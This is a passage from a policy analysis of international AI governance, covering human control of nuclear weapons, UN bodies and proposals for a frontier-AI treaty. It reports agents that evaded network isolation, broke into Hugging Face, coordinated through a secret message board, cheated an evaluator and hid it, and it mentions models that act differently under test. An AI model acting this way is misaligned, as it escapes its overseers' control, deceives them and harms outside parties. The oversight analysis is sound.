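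A government is less willing to pledge human control of nuclear weapons if it fears that a first strike will kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to act. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law addresses the same fear by calling for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command and control system.

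A military that detects and assesses an attack faster than its rival may gain an advantage, so each has a reason to automate warning and advice before the other does. Both sides are probably tempted to use AI for these steps, but the Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither was tempted to hand to AI.

### What nobody has defined or can check

The nuclear powers have not agreed on what "human control" requires. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that they had no shared definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions on how to put the principle into practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* says it is unclear whether the United States or China has followed up on the 2024 statement. Even simpler cooperation has been difficult. China reportedly gave the United States little notice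 before testing a submarine-launched missile in July 2026.

Checking compliance would be harder than in older arms control agreements, because satellite images can show missile silos but not whether software wrote the president's briefing. Pravda.Ru describes a proposal that might help by physically separating launch systems from networks that run AI and passing data to commanders only through one-way links with human operators. Inspectors could examine a cable more easily than a computer program, but no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its command network.

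The pledges have no legal force. The 2022 promise is in a conference paper, and the 2024 statement is a sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. Any later leader could abandon either without breaking a treaty.

### Whether declarations help anyway

War on the Rocks treats talks between the United States and China on AI as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. It argues that the talks should not be judged as arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement. On this view, the Lima statement was useful if it made each government slightly less afraid that the other would automate a launch, since that fear could be a reason to automate.

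The principle shows modest signs of having taken hold. It survived the change from Biden to Trump, as few international commitments on AI have. The US Congress wrote a version into its 2025 defence law, under which AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Pakistan cited other states' commitments when it endorsed the principle. This doesn't prove that the pledges changed anyone's plans, because militaries may have wanted to keep humans in charge anyway.

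A similar declaration has a discouraging history. In January 2022 the five NPT nuclear powers jointly stated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and by July the United States, Britain and France were calling on Russia in a working paper to stop its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". The Shenzhen declaration of 2026 includes the same sentence about nuclear war.

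A pledge can also make people feel safer than they are. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. They could do so without breaking the Biden-Xi statement, which their governments could still cite as proof of human control.

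The declarations are probably worth having, because they take almost no effort to make and critics can quote them. To make them useful for the rest of the decision chain, governments would have to specify what the declarations mean. The Arms Control Association suggests negotiating a binding declaration on human control, along with best practices for AI in nuclear systems. The United States and China could start smaller by telling each other which actions they consider "critical" and whether an officer in Petrov's position would still see the number of missiles.

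## The United Nations forums and their rivals

Nearly every government has endorsed human oversight of AI in non-binding texts. The broadest of these come from the UN system. Since 2025 the UN has also had two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue. Their mandates cover only civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and nuclear command.

### What nearly all states have endorsed

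UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Under it, governments should ensure that a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company, is always responsible for what an AI system does. The Recommendation defines human oversight more broadly than most agreements do, to include oversight by the public as well as by individuals. A welfare ministry that followed it would need a caseworker who can overturn a refusal and a way for the public to influence whether the ministry uses scoring software.

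The Recommendation allows people to hand control to AI in limited contexts, as long as people make that choice, but says that "as a rule" they should not cede life-and-death decisions to it. Allowing exceptions is sensible, because an implanted defibrillator has to deliver a shock within seconds, without waiting for a doctor. But the text does not set out who may grant exceptions or on what evidence, so a hospital could also claim one for software that chooses which patients get an intensive care bed.

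Under the OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019, companies and others that build or run AI should provide for human agency and oversight, and should let people harmed by an output challenge it. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. These powers are close to those of the overseer in Article 14 of the AI Act, but the OECD principles are not legally binding. The G20, which includes China, India and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's in 2019, within weeks of the OECD adopting them.

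The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. It includes a commitment "to ensure human oversight of technology in ways that advance sustainable development" and human rights. The UN's new expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, quotes this line in its first report (2026). The line doesn't specify what an overseer must be able to do.

### Whether these texts changed any law

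The clearest legal influence is on definitions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both define an AI system largely in the OECD's terms. The definition helps determine which software a law covers, but it doesn't give overseers any power. UNESCO has helped dozens of governments assess whether their laws and institutions are ready for AI, and the Compact led to the two new UN bodies. None of this shows that any official can now overturn a decision they couldn't overturn before.

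Any effect of UNESCO's text on national rules would be hard to detect even if it existed. Almost every country endorsed the text, so researchers have hardly any non-endorsers for comparison. They face the same problem with the Convention on the Rights of the Child. A country that requires human review may also have copied the rule from the GDPR without consulting UNESCO's text.

Governments have not collected much evidence either. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and company codes, and found that they rarely measure whether they work in practice. Some have no measuring tools, and others measure only inputs, such as how many training programmes a government runs. The Panel warns that governance without effective measurement risks becoming symbolic, and that warning applies fairly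 well to the soft law on human oversight.

### A panel that gives evidence but no advice

The General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Panel has 40 members from all regions, whom the General Assembly appointed to serve in their personal capacity. They include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

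The Panel's findings do not need UN approval, according to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's main reports line by line. The AI panel can therefore publish quickly and bluntly, but governments have not committed themselves to its conclusions. The AI panel also makes no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs think recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

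The preliminary report of July 2026 describes human oversight as "not yet operationalized as a measurable requirement". An inspector would need concrete expectations about when a person can intervene, whether anyone can reverse what the system did, and who is accountable for it. Governments have repeated the phrase "human oversight" in successive texts without setting these expectations.

The case of OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal shows what such expectations might look like. A rule on intervention could require a company to stop any test agent within, say, five minutes of its leaving the permitted systems, and to prove in drills that it can. A rule on reversibility would require records good enough to find and remove whatever the agent left behind. A rule on accountability would make a named manager answerable for the test. OpenAI took 54 days to document what its agent had done,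 so it would have failed the first requirement badly.

The report also supports the finding from the experiments on overseers that a human reviewer, whether at the end of a process or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. The Panel suggests giving people tasks that involve great uncertainty, depend heavily on context, require ethical judgement or cannot yet be checked automatically. A welfare office that followed this advice would let software pay straightforward claims and give the warehouse worker's disputed medical file to a person with enough time to read it.

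Governments would have trouble testing frontier models for themselves. Developers largely design the safety tests, and officials mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. The models may also detect tests and behave differently during them. The Panel wants evaluators to test the whole system in use, including its tools and the people who work with it, because laboratory tests may miss risks that appear in a rushed office.

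### The brief on OpenAI's agents

The Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Between May and July, without a human directing the individual steps, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

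The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI did halt these agents, but the Panel concludes that this does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate when one might happen.

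There were too many agents for people to supervise closely. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up*. Someone who spent ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. Useful oversight of such a system has to rely on automatic alarms and limits set beforehand.

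The brief also argues for international cooperation on the grounds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This argument doesn't depend on trust between governments. If a new kind of failure caused twelve break-ins in a year, each in a different country, each government would probably treat its case as an isolated accident. A shared register would show that the cases were similar. Aviation authorities already learn from incidents in this way. The Panel reviewed their methods, along with those used in nuclear power and cybersecurity, as options for governments. Digital Trends writes that the Panel "wants" measures such as kill switches, which overstates the Panel's position.

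In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel's brief treats a company's poor conduct as a technical mystery and sidelines the established remedy of corporate liability. They also criticise the Panel for a lack of openness about how it works.

This criticism is partly fair. The Panel recorded OpenAI's lapses, and its press release describes the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The brief lists failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response", as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The Panel is more concerned, however, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. National courts and fines could deal with much of the problem if it is mainly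 negligence. But if training produces agents that work around their safeguards, even a careful company might lose control of them, and it would not learn from fines how to prevent that. Both explanations can be true, and a company facing heavy liability would have more reason to solve the training problem or to delay its tests until it had.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member state could attend, and the UN counted delegations from 163 countries. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states sat at the same table, but they seem to have confused the states invited with those that came. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from business, research and civil society took part.

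The meeting gave many governments a rare opportunity to take part. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, are not involved in major discussions on governing AI. The General Assembly's president chose the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to co-chair the meeting. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice as an attempt to move the discussion away from the Western countries that usually dominate it.

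One of the four themes covered human oversight, human rights, transparency and accountability. The UN's human rights office and the World Bank organised the session on it. IT-Online reports that before the meeting, Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, called for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight" and hoped that Geneva would be AI's "San Francisco moment". He was referring to the 1945 conference at which 50 states agreed the UN Charter. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, a participant's account from the G20 Interfaith Forum, describes several leaders warning that the top AI companies are reducing human control, and arguing that only the UN has the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds.

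In the consultations beforehand, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups sent in more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Only governments ranked capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly, according to Tanner and colleagues.

The San Francisco conference lasted two months and produced a binding treaty. The Geneva meeting lasted two days and produced a summary by its co-chairs, which they published on 8 September. They saw four areas of emerging convergence, listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

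- AI holds great promise, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills need sustained investment.
- Governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

None of the four mentions human oversight. Governments did not negotiate the list, so the omission does not mean they rejected oversight, and the co-chairs may have considered it part of human rights. But the co-chairs apparently heard no shared position on oversight strong enough to include. In January, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed something more ambitious, a roadmap with several annexes. One would create a common framework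 for testing frontier models, and another would be a negotiated declaration that included expectations for human oversight in communications.

The Dialogue's next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. They are expected to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). A measurable definition of human oversight would be a good candidate, since the Panel has identified the gap and filling it would require little of governments. However, the Dialogue's mandate covers only this one further session, while the Panel's lasts three years. António Guterres, the Dialogue's most prominent supporter, leaves office at the end of 2026.

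### What governments said they wanted

The statements in Geneva differed most on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay each referred to AI "grounded in international human rights law", according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did the statements of Turkey, Japan or a group of countries that promotes cooperation on AI capacity.

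This isn't a simple split between rich and poor countries. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 but made the point in its own statement, and a statement for so many governments can include only what they all accept. Japan is a rich democracy that has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, so its silence in a short speech is weak evidence that it opposes human rights rules for AI.

In many countries, human oversight of AI depends on the access that the Group of 77 stresses. The Panel notes that countries relying on foreign models and data centres may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A nurse who knows both languages would catch that mistake, but a health ministry would need test data in Tigrinya to find out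 how often such mistakes happen, however many reviewers it appointed.

Access can also make oversight worse. A government that receives cheap computing power and a free model may automate its benefits office long before it has trained anyone to review the results. The countries calling for capacity could reasonably ask for help with inspectors and test data as well as machines. The co-chairs' summary stresses building capacity over mere access. According to EJIL: Talk!, universal access is the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver actual commitments. If so, supporters of human oversight would have reason to attach their demands to aid that provides access.

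The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, which is the problem the two-state game describes. The United States sent an adviser, Katie Strickland, whose remarks emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting of ministers on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach at a press conference in New York.

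France argued that the subject belongs in the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The argument matters because the Council, unlike the General Assembly, can issue orders that bind every UN member. In 2004, its resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every state to make its AI companies report when they lose control of an agent. Only the Council's fifteen members would vote on it, so it would not need the years of signatures and ratifications that treaties do.

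But any of the five permanent members, including the United States, can veto such a resolution. That day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Six days later President Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord with AI companies. The United States still talks to other governments about AI, and by then it had a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, but it objects to giving an international body authority over American companies.

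Guterres wants the opposite. After the Panel's brief appeared, he urged governments to create a new international body to set standards for AI.

The NYU centre describes the United States and China as taking opposite positions at the Council. China has supported a larger UN role for years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control at all times and supported UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI. China risks little by this support at present, since the Dialogue cannot impose rules on anyone and China has a veto in the Council. The support would mean more if China proposed a rule that its own companies would find hard to follow.

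### The organisation signed in Shanghai

China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders later that year. In July 2026, at China's annual AI conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

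Chinese officials say the organisation will help countries cooperate more closely on innovation. At the same conference, China's planning agency released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open technology and security governance. It also released a collection of examples of AI in use in more than 20 countries. These are mostly offers of help with AI, in line with what the Group of 77 asked for in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues do not describe the organisation as having any power to make binding rules, inspect companies or require a person to oversee a decision.

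The organisation could still affect human oversight through what it supplies. If it supplied software to a member's benefits office, it could insist that officials be able to stop the software, and could train them to do so. It could also supply the software without conditions. Governments wary of European or American demands might prefer that, and the organisation would then encourage the race to the bottom that Viola warned about. China's repeated support for human control gives members a reason to ask for software that officials can stop, and for the training to do so.

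### One forum for everyone, or several clubs

Other groups of countries also work on AI, but none includes both AI superpowers, the United States and China. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The G7 leaders met in France in June 2026 and invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies to lunch. The table compares these groups with the UN forums.

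| Forum | Participants | US or China | Main business on AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | 163 delegations | Both | Four themes, including human oversight |
| UN Security Council | 15 members | Both, each with a veto | A meeting on frontier AI and loss of control |
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | US | Child safety, supply chains, incident sharing |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | US | Supply chains and economic growth |
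| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | China | Founding agreement |

Small groups find it easier to agree. If each government independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a clause on human oversight, and one objection were enough to block it, the clause would pass about 93% of the time among seven governments, 75% among 29 and 19% among 163. Real governments influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they fit the finding by Hoffman and colleagues that treaties tend to have smaller effects when more countries negotiate them.

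A club can also punish its members by withholding benefits. In the two-state game, a state gains 1 by dropping human review, so a penalty above 4 would deter it even if the chance of detection were only one in four. The Dialogue cannot impose any penalty, and it would stop being universal if it expelled anyone. Pax Silica could exclude a member from its chip arrangements, which may well be worth more to a government than the savings from dropping reviewers. But Pax Silica's members have not made human oversight a condition of anything. The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement from Pax Silica's June summit in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

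Small groups of governments can also lose interest quickly. The G7 launched its code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process, and its officials updated the reporting system for companies in May 2026. A month later, the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts. An organisation with a permanent staff and a fixed calendar takes longer to get started, but governments are less likely to forget about it. The Dialogue does not have that security beyond May 2027.

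The strongest argument for the universal forum is its legitimacy. A government is more likely to enforce a rule it helped to write, and less likely to suspect that the rule protects foreign companies. If Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation each developed rules, a country that bought software from both sides might have to train its caseworkers to two standards. The NYU centre sees including every country as the UN's main difficulty, because they all have to agree on more than the minimum each already accepts.

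The OECD principles suggest a way to combine the two. A fairly small group wrote them, the G20 endorsed a version that China and Russia could accept, and European lawmakers then borrowed the definition of AI. EJIL: Talk! describes the Dialogue as a place to compare countries' approaches and, where appropriate, make them compatible. A club could draft a measurable standard for overseers, test it in its members' benefits offices and banks, and bring the results to the United Nations. This would work better for welfare software than for frontier AI, because the countries that build frontier systems are also the ones most able to reject a standard.

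According to the Panel, in 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%. A club without China could therefore cover at most 85% of that computing power, and a club without the United States at most 25%. An agreement between just those two countries could cover 90%, more than either club, but it would bind no other country.

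## Proposals for a treaty on the most capable AI systems

Proposals for a treaty on frontier AI are based on the possibility that an AI system might not stop when told to, whereas the nuclear pledges and the AI Act's oversight rules assume that it will. Supporters of a treaty want governments to agree on limits before companies build systems that nobody can reliably direct or shut down. By late November 2026, governments had not begun to negotiate such a treaty. The United States and China had agreed only to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

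### What the Hugging Face incident changed

Until 2026, most evidence that AI agents might evade human control came from laboratory demonstrations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, several models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI had kept for internal use.

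OpenAI had not asked for any of this and describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The incident is weaker evidence about how AI products behave in ordinary use, because the company was testing hacking ability and had reduced the models' safeguards. But developers need such tests to find out what a model can do, so a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

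The company also had chances to prevent the attack. It missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour first appeared more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that alignment, the effort to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend, had failed as much as security had.

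Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Their published 91-page analysis therefore cannot confirm what happened in May and June.

The incident gave diplomats a concrete case to discuss. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. Days before the session opened, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats. AI was already getting more attention before the incident, so it is hard to say how much of this the incident caused.

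American politicians are divided over AI regulation. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### Four proposals

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" limits that no AI system or developer may cross. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced it at the General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it.

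Calls to slow down have also come from inside the industry. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published the strictest of the four proposals in November 2025. This draft agreement would cap how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

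| Proposal | Whom it binds | What triggers the rule | Who inspects | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-lines call | States, and AI providers through them | Crossing a line that governments have yet to define | Not named | "Robust enforcement mechanisms", not specified |
| Amodei's essay | Companies that volunteer | No fixed threshold | Evaluators inside each company | Damage to reputation |
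| Certification | Member states, and companies through national law | National oversight below an international standard | An international body checks states, which check companies | Members block AI imports and chip exports |
| MIRI draft | Member states, led by the US and China | Training above 10^24 operations, or banned research | An international technical body and national intelligence | Escalating measures such as sanctions |

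Red lines have the advantage of targeting dangerous behaviour directly, however little a system cost to build. If governments had agreed that no AI system may enter outside computers without permission, OpenAI's agents would clearly have crossed that line, but the rule would have helped Hugging Face only after the harm was done. To prevent the harm, governments would have to require companies to show beforehand that a model will not cross the line.

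It is difficult to show that an AI system will not cross a prohibited line. A company that ran 300 independent tests and saw no violation could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of runs would cross it. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages in OpenAI's tests, and 1% of them would be about 12 agents. The estimate would be too optimistic if the model recognised the tests and behaved better during them.

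The end-2026 deadline was always ambitious because the call left governments to decide where to draw the lines, who would inspect compliance and what the penalties would be. With about a month left, they had settled none of these.

Voluntary pacing can start sooner because it needs no treaty. Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An evaluator inside OpenAI in May might have noticed what its staff missed. However, a company can tell its evaluators which weeks to examine, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood. An open letter is not binding, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, so governments might have to authorise any joint slowdown.

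Trager and colleagues would use trade to deal with the problem of competitors. Governments would agree on minimum standards, and the new organisation would certify countries whose regulators enforce them on civilian AI. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

Aviation works in a similar way. The UN's civil aviation agency sets safety standards and audits national regulators, and governments act on any failings. In December 2015 the US regulator downgraded Thailand's safety rating because Thai oversight of airlines fell short of those standards. Thai airlines could not open new routes to the United States until the US regulator restored the rating in 2025.

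But Thailand needed American routes far more than the United States needed Thai airlines. In AI, the United States is both the largest supplier and the country most likely to fail certification. As Tanner and colleagues explain, a US executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. If certification required licences, members would have to refuse American products. Few governments would accept that loss, because the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters.

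MIRI's draft would cap training at 10^24 operations, whether or not there is evidence that a particular model is dangerous. That is probably less than leading models have needed since 2023, so companies could keep running existing models but could not train more capable successors at the usual scale. The cap would almost certainly have made it illegal to train the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with a great many models that never attack anyone.

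### How inspectors could count computation

Training a frontier model takes so much computation that the equipment is hard to hide. Take a model trained with 10^26 operations, the amount above which California's 2025 law treats a model as frontier AI. A modern AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, but typically achieves perhaps 40% of that because it spends time waiting for data. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so:

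10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations per chip per day

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, and the grid operator knows where the electricity goes. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could also compare factory sales records with the chips that each country declares.

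Inspectors who find a data centre would still need to know what its chips are doing, because a site that trains a new model may look much the same from outside as one that runs existing models for customers. Training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data almost constantly, so monitors on the network connections could provide a clue that training is under way without revealing the model itself.

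This method becomes less reliable as developers learn to do more with less. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. If that pace continued, the site needed to match today's 10^26-operation model would shrink quickly:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
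|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 450 | 0.6 MW |

Faster chips would reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability. A treaty with a fixed cap on chips would therefore permit more capable models every year, unless its members kept lowering the cap. Each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under inspection.

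Developers could also split the same training run across, for example, thirty sites with about 1,000 chips each, and each site would use only about 1.4 megawatts. The run would waste some computing time because long-distance links are slower than the cables inside one building. Researchers have already trained smaller models this way, though. Inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards, since no single building would stand out.

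A third weakness of a cap on training is that a model can improve after its main training. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking problem on 5% of its attempts, and a simple program can check whether an attempt worked. With 60 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. The cap does not count this extra computation because it happens while the model is in use.

MIRI's draft is meant to close these gaps with a low cap and wide monitoring. It sets a separate limit on later training of existing models, bans research that would make dangerous systems easier to build, and requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen of these chips would take about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations, so an unmonitored cluster could not easily exceed it. The research ban would be harder to enforce, because a better training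 method may begin as a few pages of mathematics.

Another problem is that models can be copied. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, argues in Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* that AI is more diffuse than nuclear technology, and that proliferation is easy once a capability exists as software. A trillion-parameter model takes up roughly two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who stole one would avoid the 2.9 million chip-days, so any cap would also need strict rules on how developers store their models.

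A computing cap is therefore practical to verify now, but probably for only a few years unless its members keep tightening it.

### A human decision leaves less to inspect

Foreign inspectors cannot count equipment to check compliance with a rule that a human must decide. If a welfare office stopped reading files and let its software refuse claims alone, it could keep the same building, servers and electricity bill, because scoring 1,000 claims a day takes very little computation.

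The same difficulty applies to the understanding that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which requires humans to take part in major military operations. A general's signature on a plan would not show whether the general had studied it for two hours or glanced at a screen. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), and they still have to decide which operations are major.

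An office could make its logs harder to falsify by adding to each entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If anyone later deleted or changed a record, the fingerprints would no longer match. Each evening the office could send the latest fingerprint to an international inspectorate. This would reveal nothing about the claimants, but the government could no longer rewrite that day's log without being caught.

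Inspectors could then check a random sample of refusals. If officials approve 2% of refusals without opening the file, and the log records when they open files, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one whose file nobody opened. An inspectorate could manage this even for a large office, because the sample hardly needs to grow if the office handles ten million claims instead of ten thousand.

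Officials who know what a log records can open every file, wait ten minutes and approve it unread. Inspectors would still need test files with known answers to check whether officials were paying attention. Governments might accept such audits of benefits offices, but they would be unlikely to accept them at military headquarters, where the records would reveal war plans.

Logs are more useful for supervising AI agents, because an agent acts by sending commands that software can record. An inspector could see which command first took the agent outside its permitted systems and how long the agent ran before someone stopped it. METR and Redwood were able to work out how OpenAI's agents had collaborated through a secret message board. Inspectors under a treaty could do the same, provided they, not the company, chose which dates to examine.

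### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that a treaty would sacrifice the benefits of AI. Trump has vowed not to permit rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". Palacio replies that nobody would board an aircraft or take a new drug if its safety depended only on the manufacturer's goodwill. That is a good defence of certification, which lets products reach the market once regulators are satisfied. It is a weaker defence of MIRI's cap, which would prohibit a large model even if its developer could show that it was safe. Supporters of the cap can reply that people would keep today's models, which they have barely begun to use fully. Still, someone with a disease that only a more capable model could help to cure would have to go without that cure.

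Others worry that a treaty would concentrate power. The United States and China would lead MIRI's coalition, and its inspectors would know the location of nearly every large cluster. Licensing also tends to favour companies that can afford lawyers. Even without a treaty, however, a few companies and two governments already control most frontier AI, and countries such as Australia learn what happened only when a company decides to tell them. Palacio proposes giving developing countries and "middle powers" a say in any agreement. That would make the rules more legitimate, but the countries with most of the chips might then refuse to join.

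Cheating is a more serious problem for frontier AI than for benefits decisions. In the two-state game, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty had to match the gain from cheating, which was only 1. If a government believed that secretly building superintelligence was worth 50, the penalty would have to be about 56, even with a 90% chance of detection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a threat might deter a small country, but against a nuclear power it could start the catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

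Supporters have a better reply: early detection removes the gain from cheating. A 100-day training run produces nothing very useful in its first month. If other states find the site by then, they can cut off its chips or resume their own programmes before the cheating state has an advantage. This argument holds only while training needs large sites and takes months, so it will become less convincing as the numbers in the table shrink.

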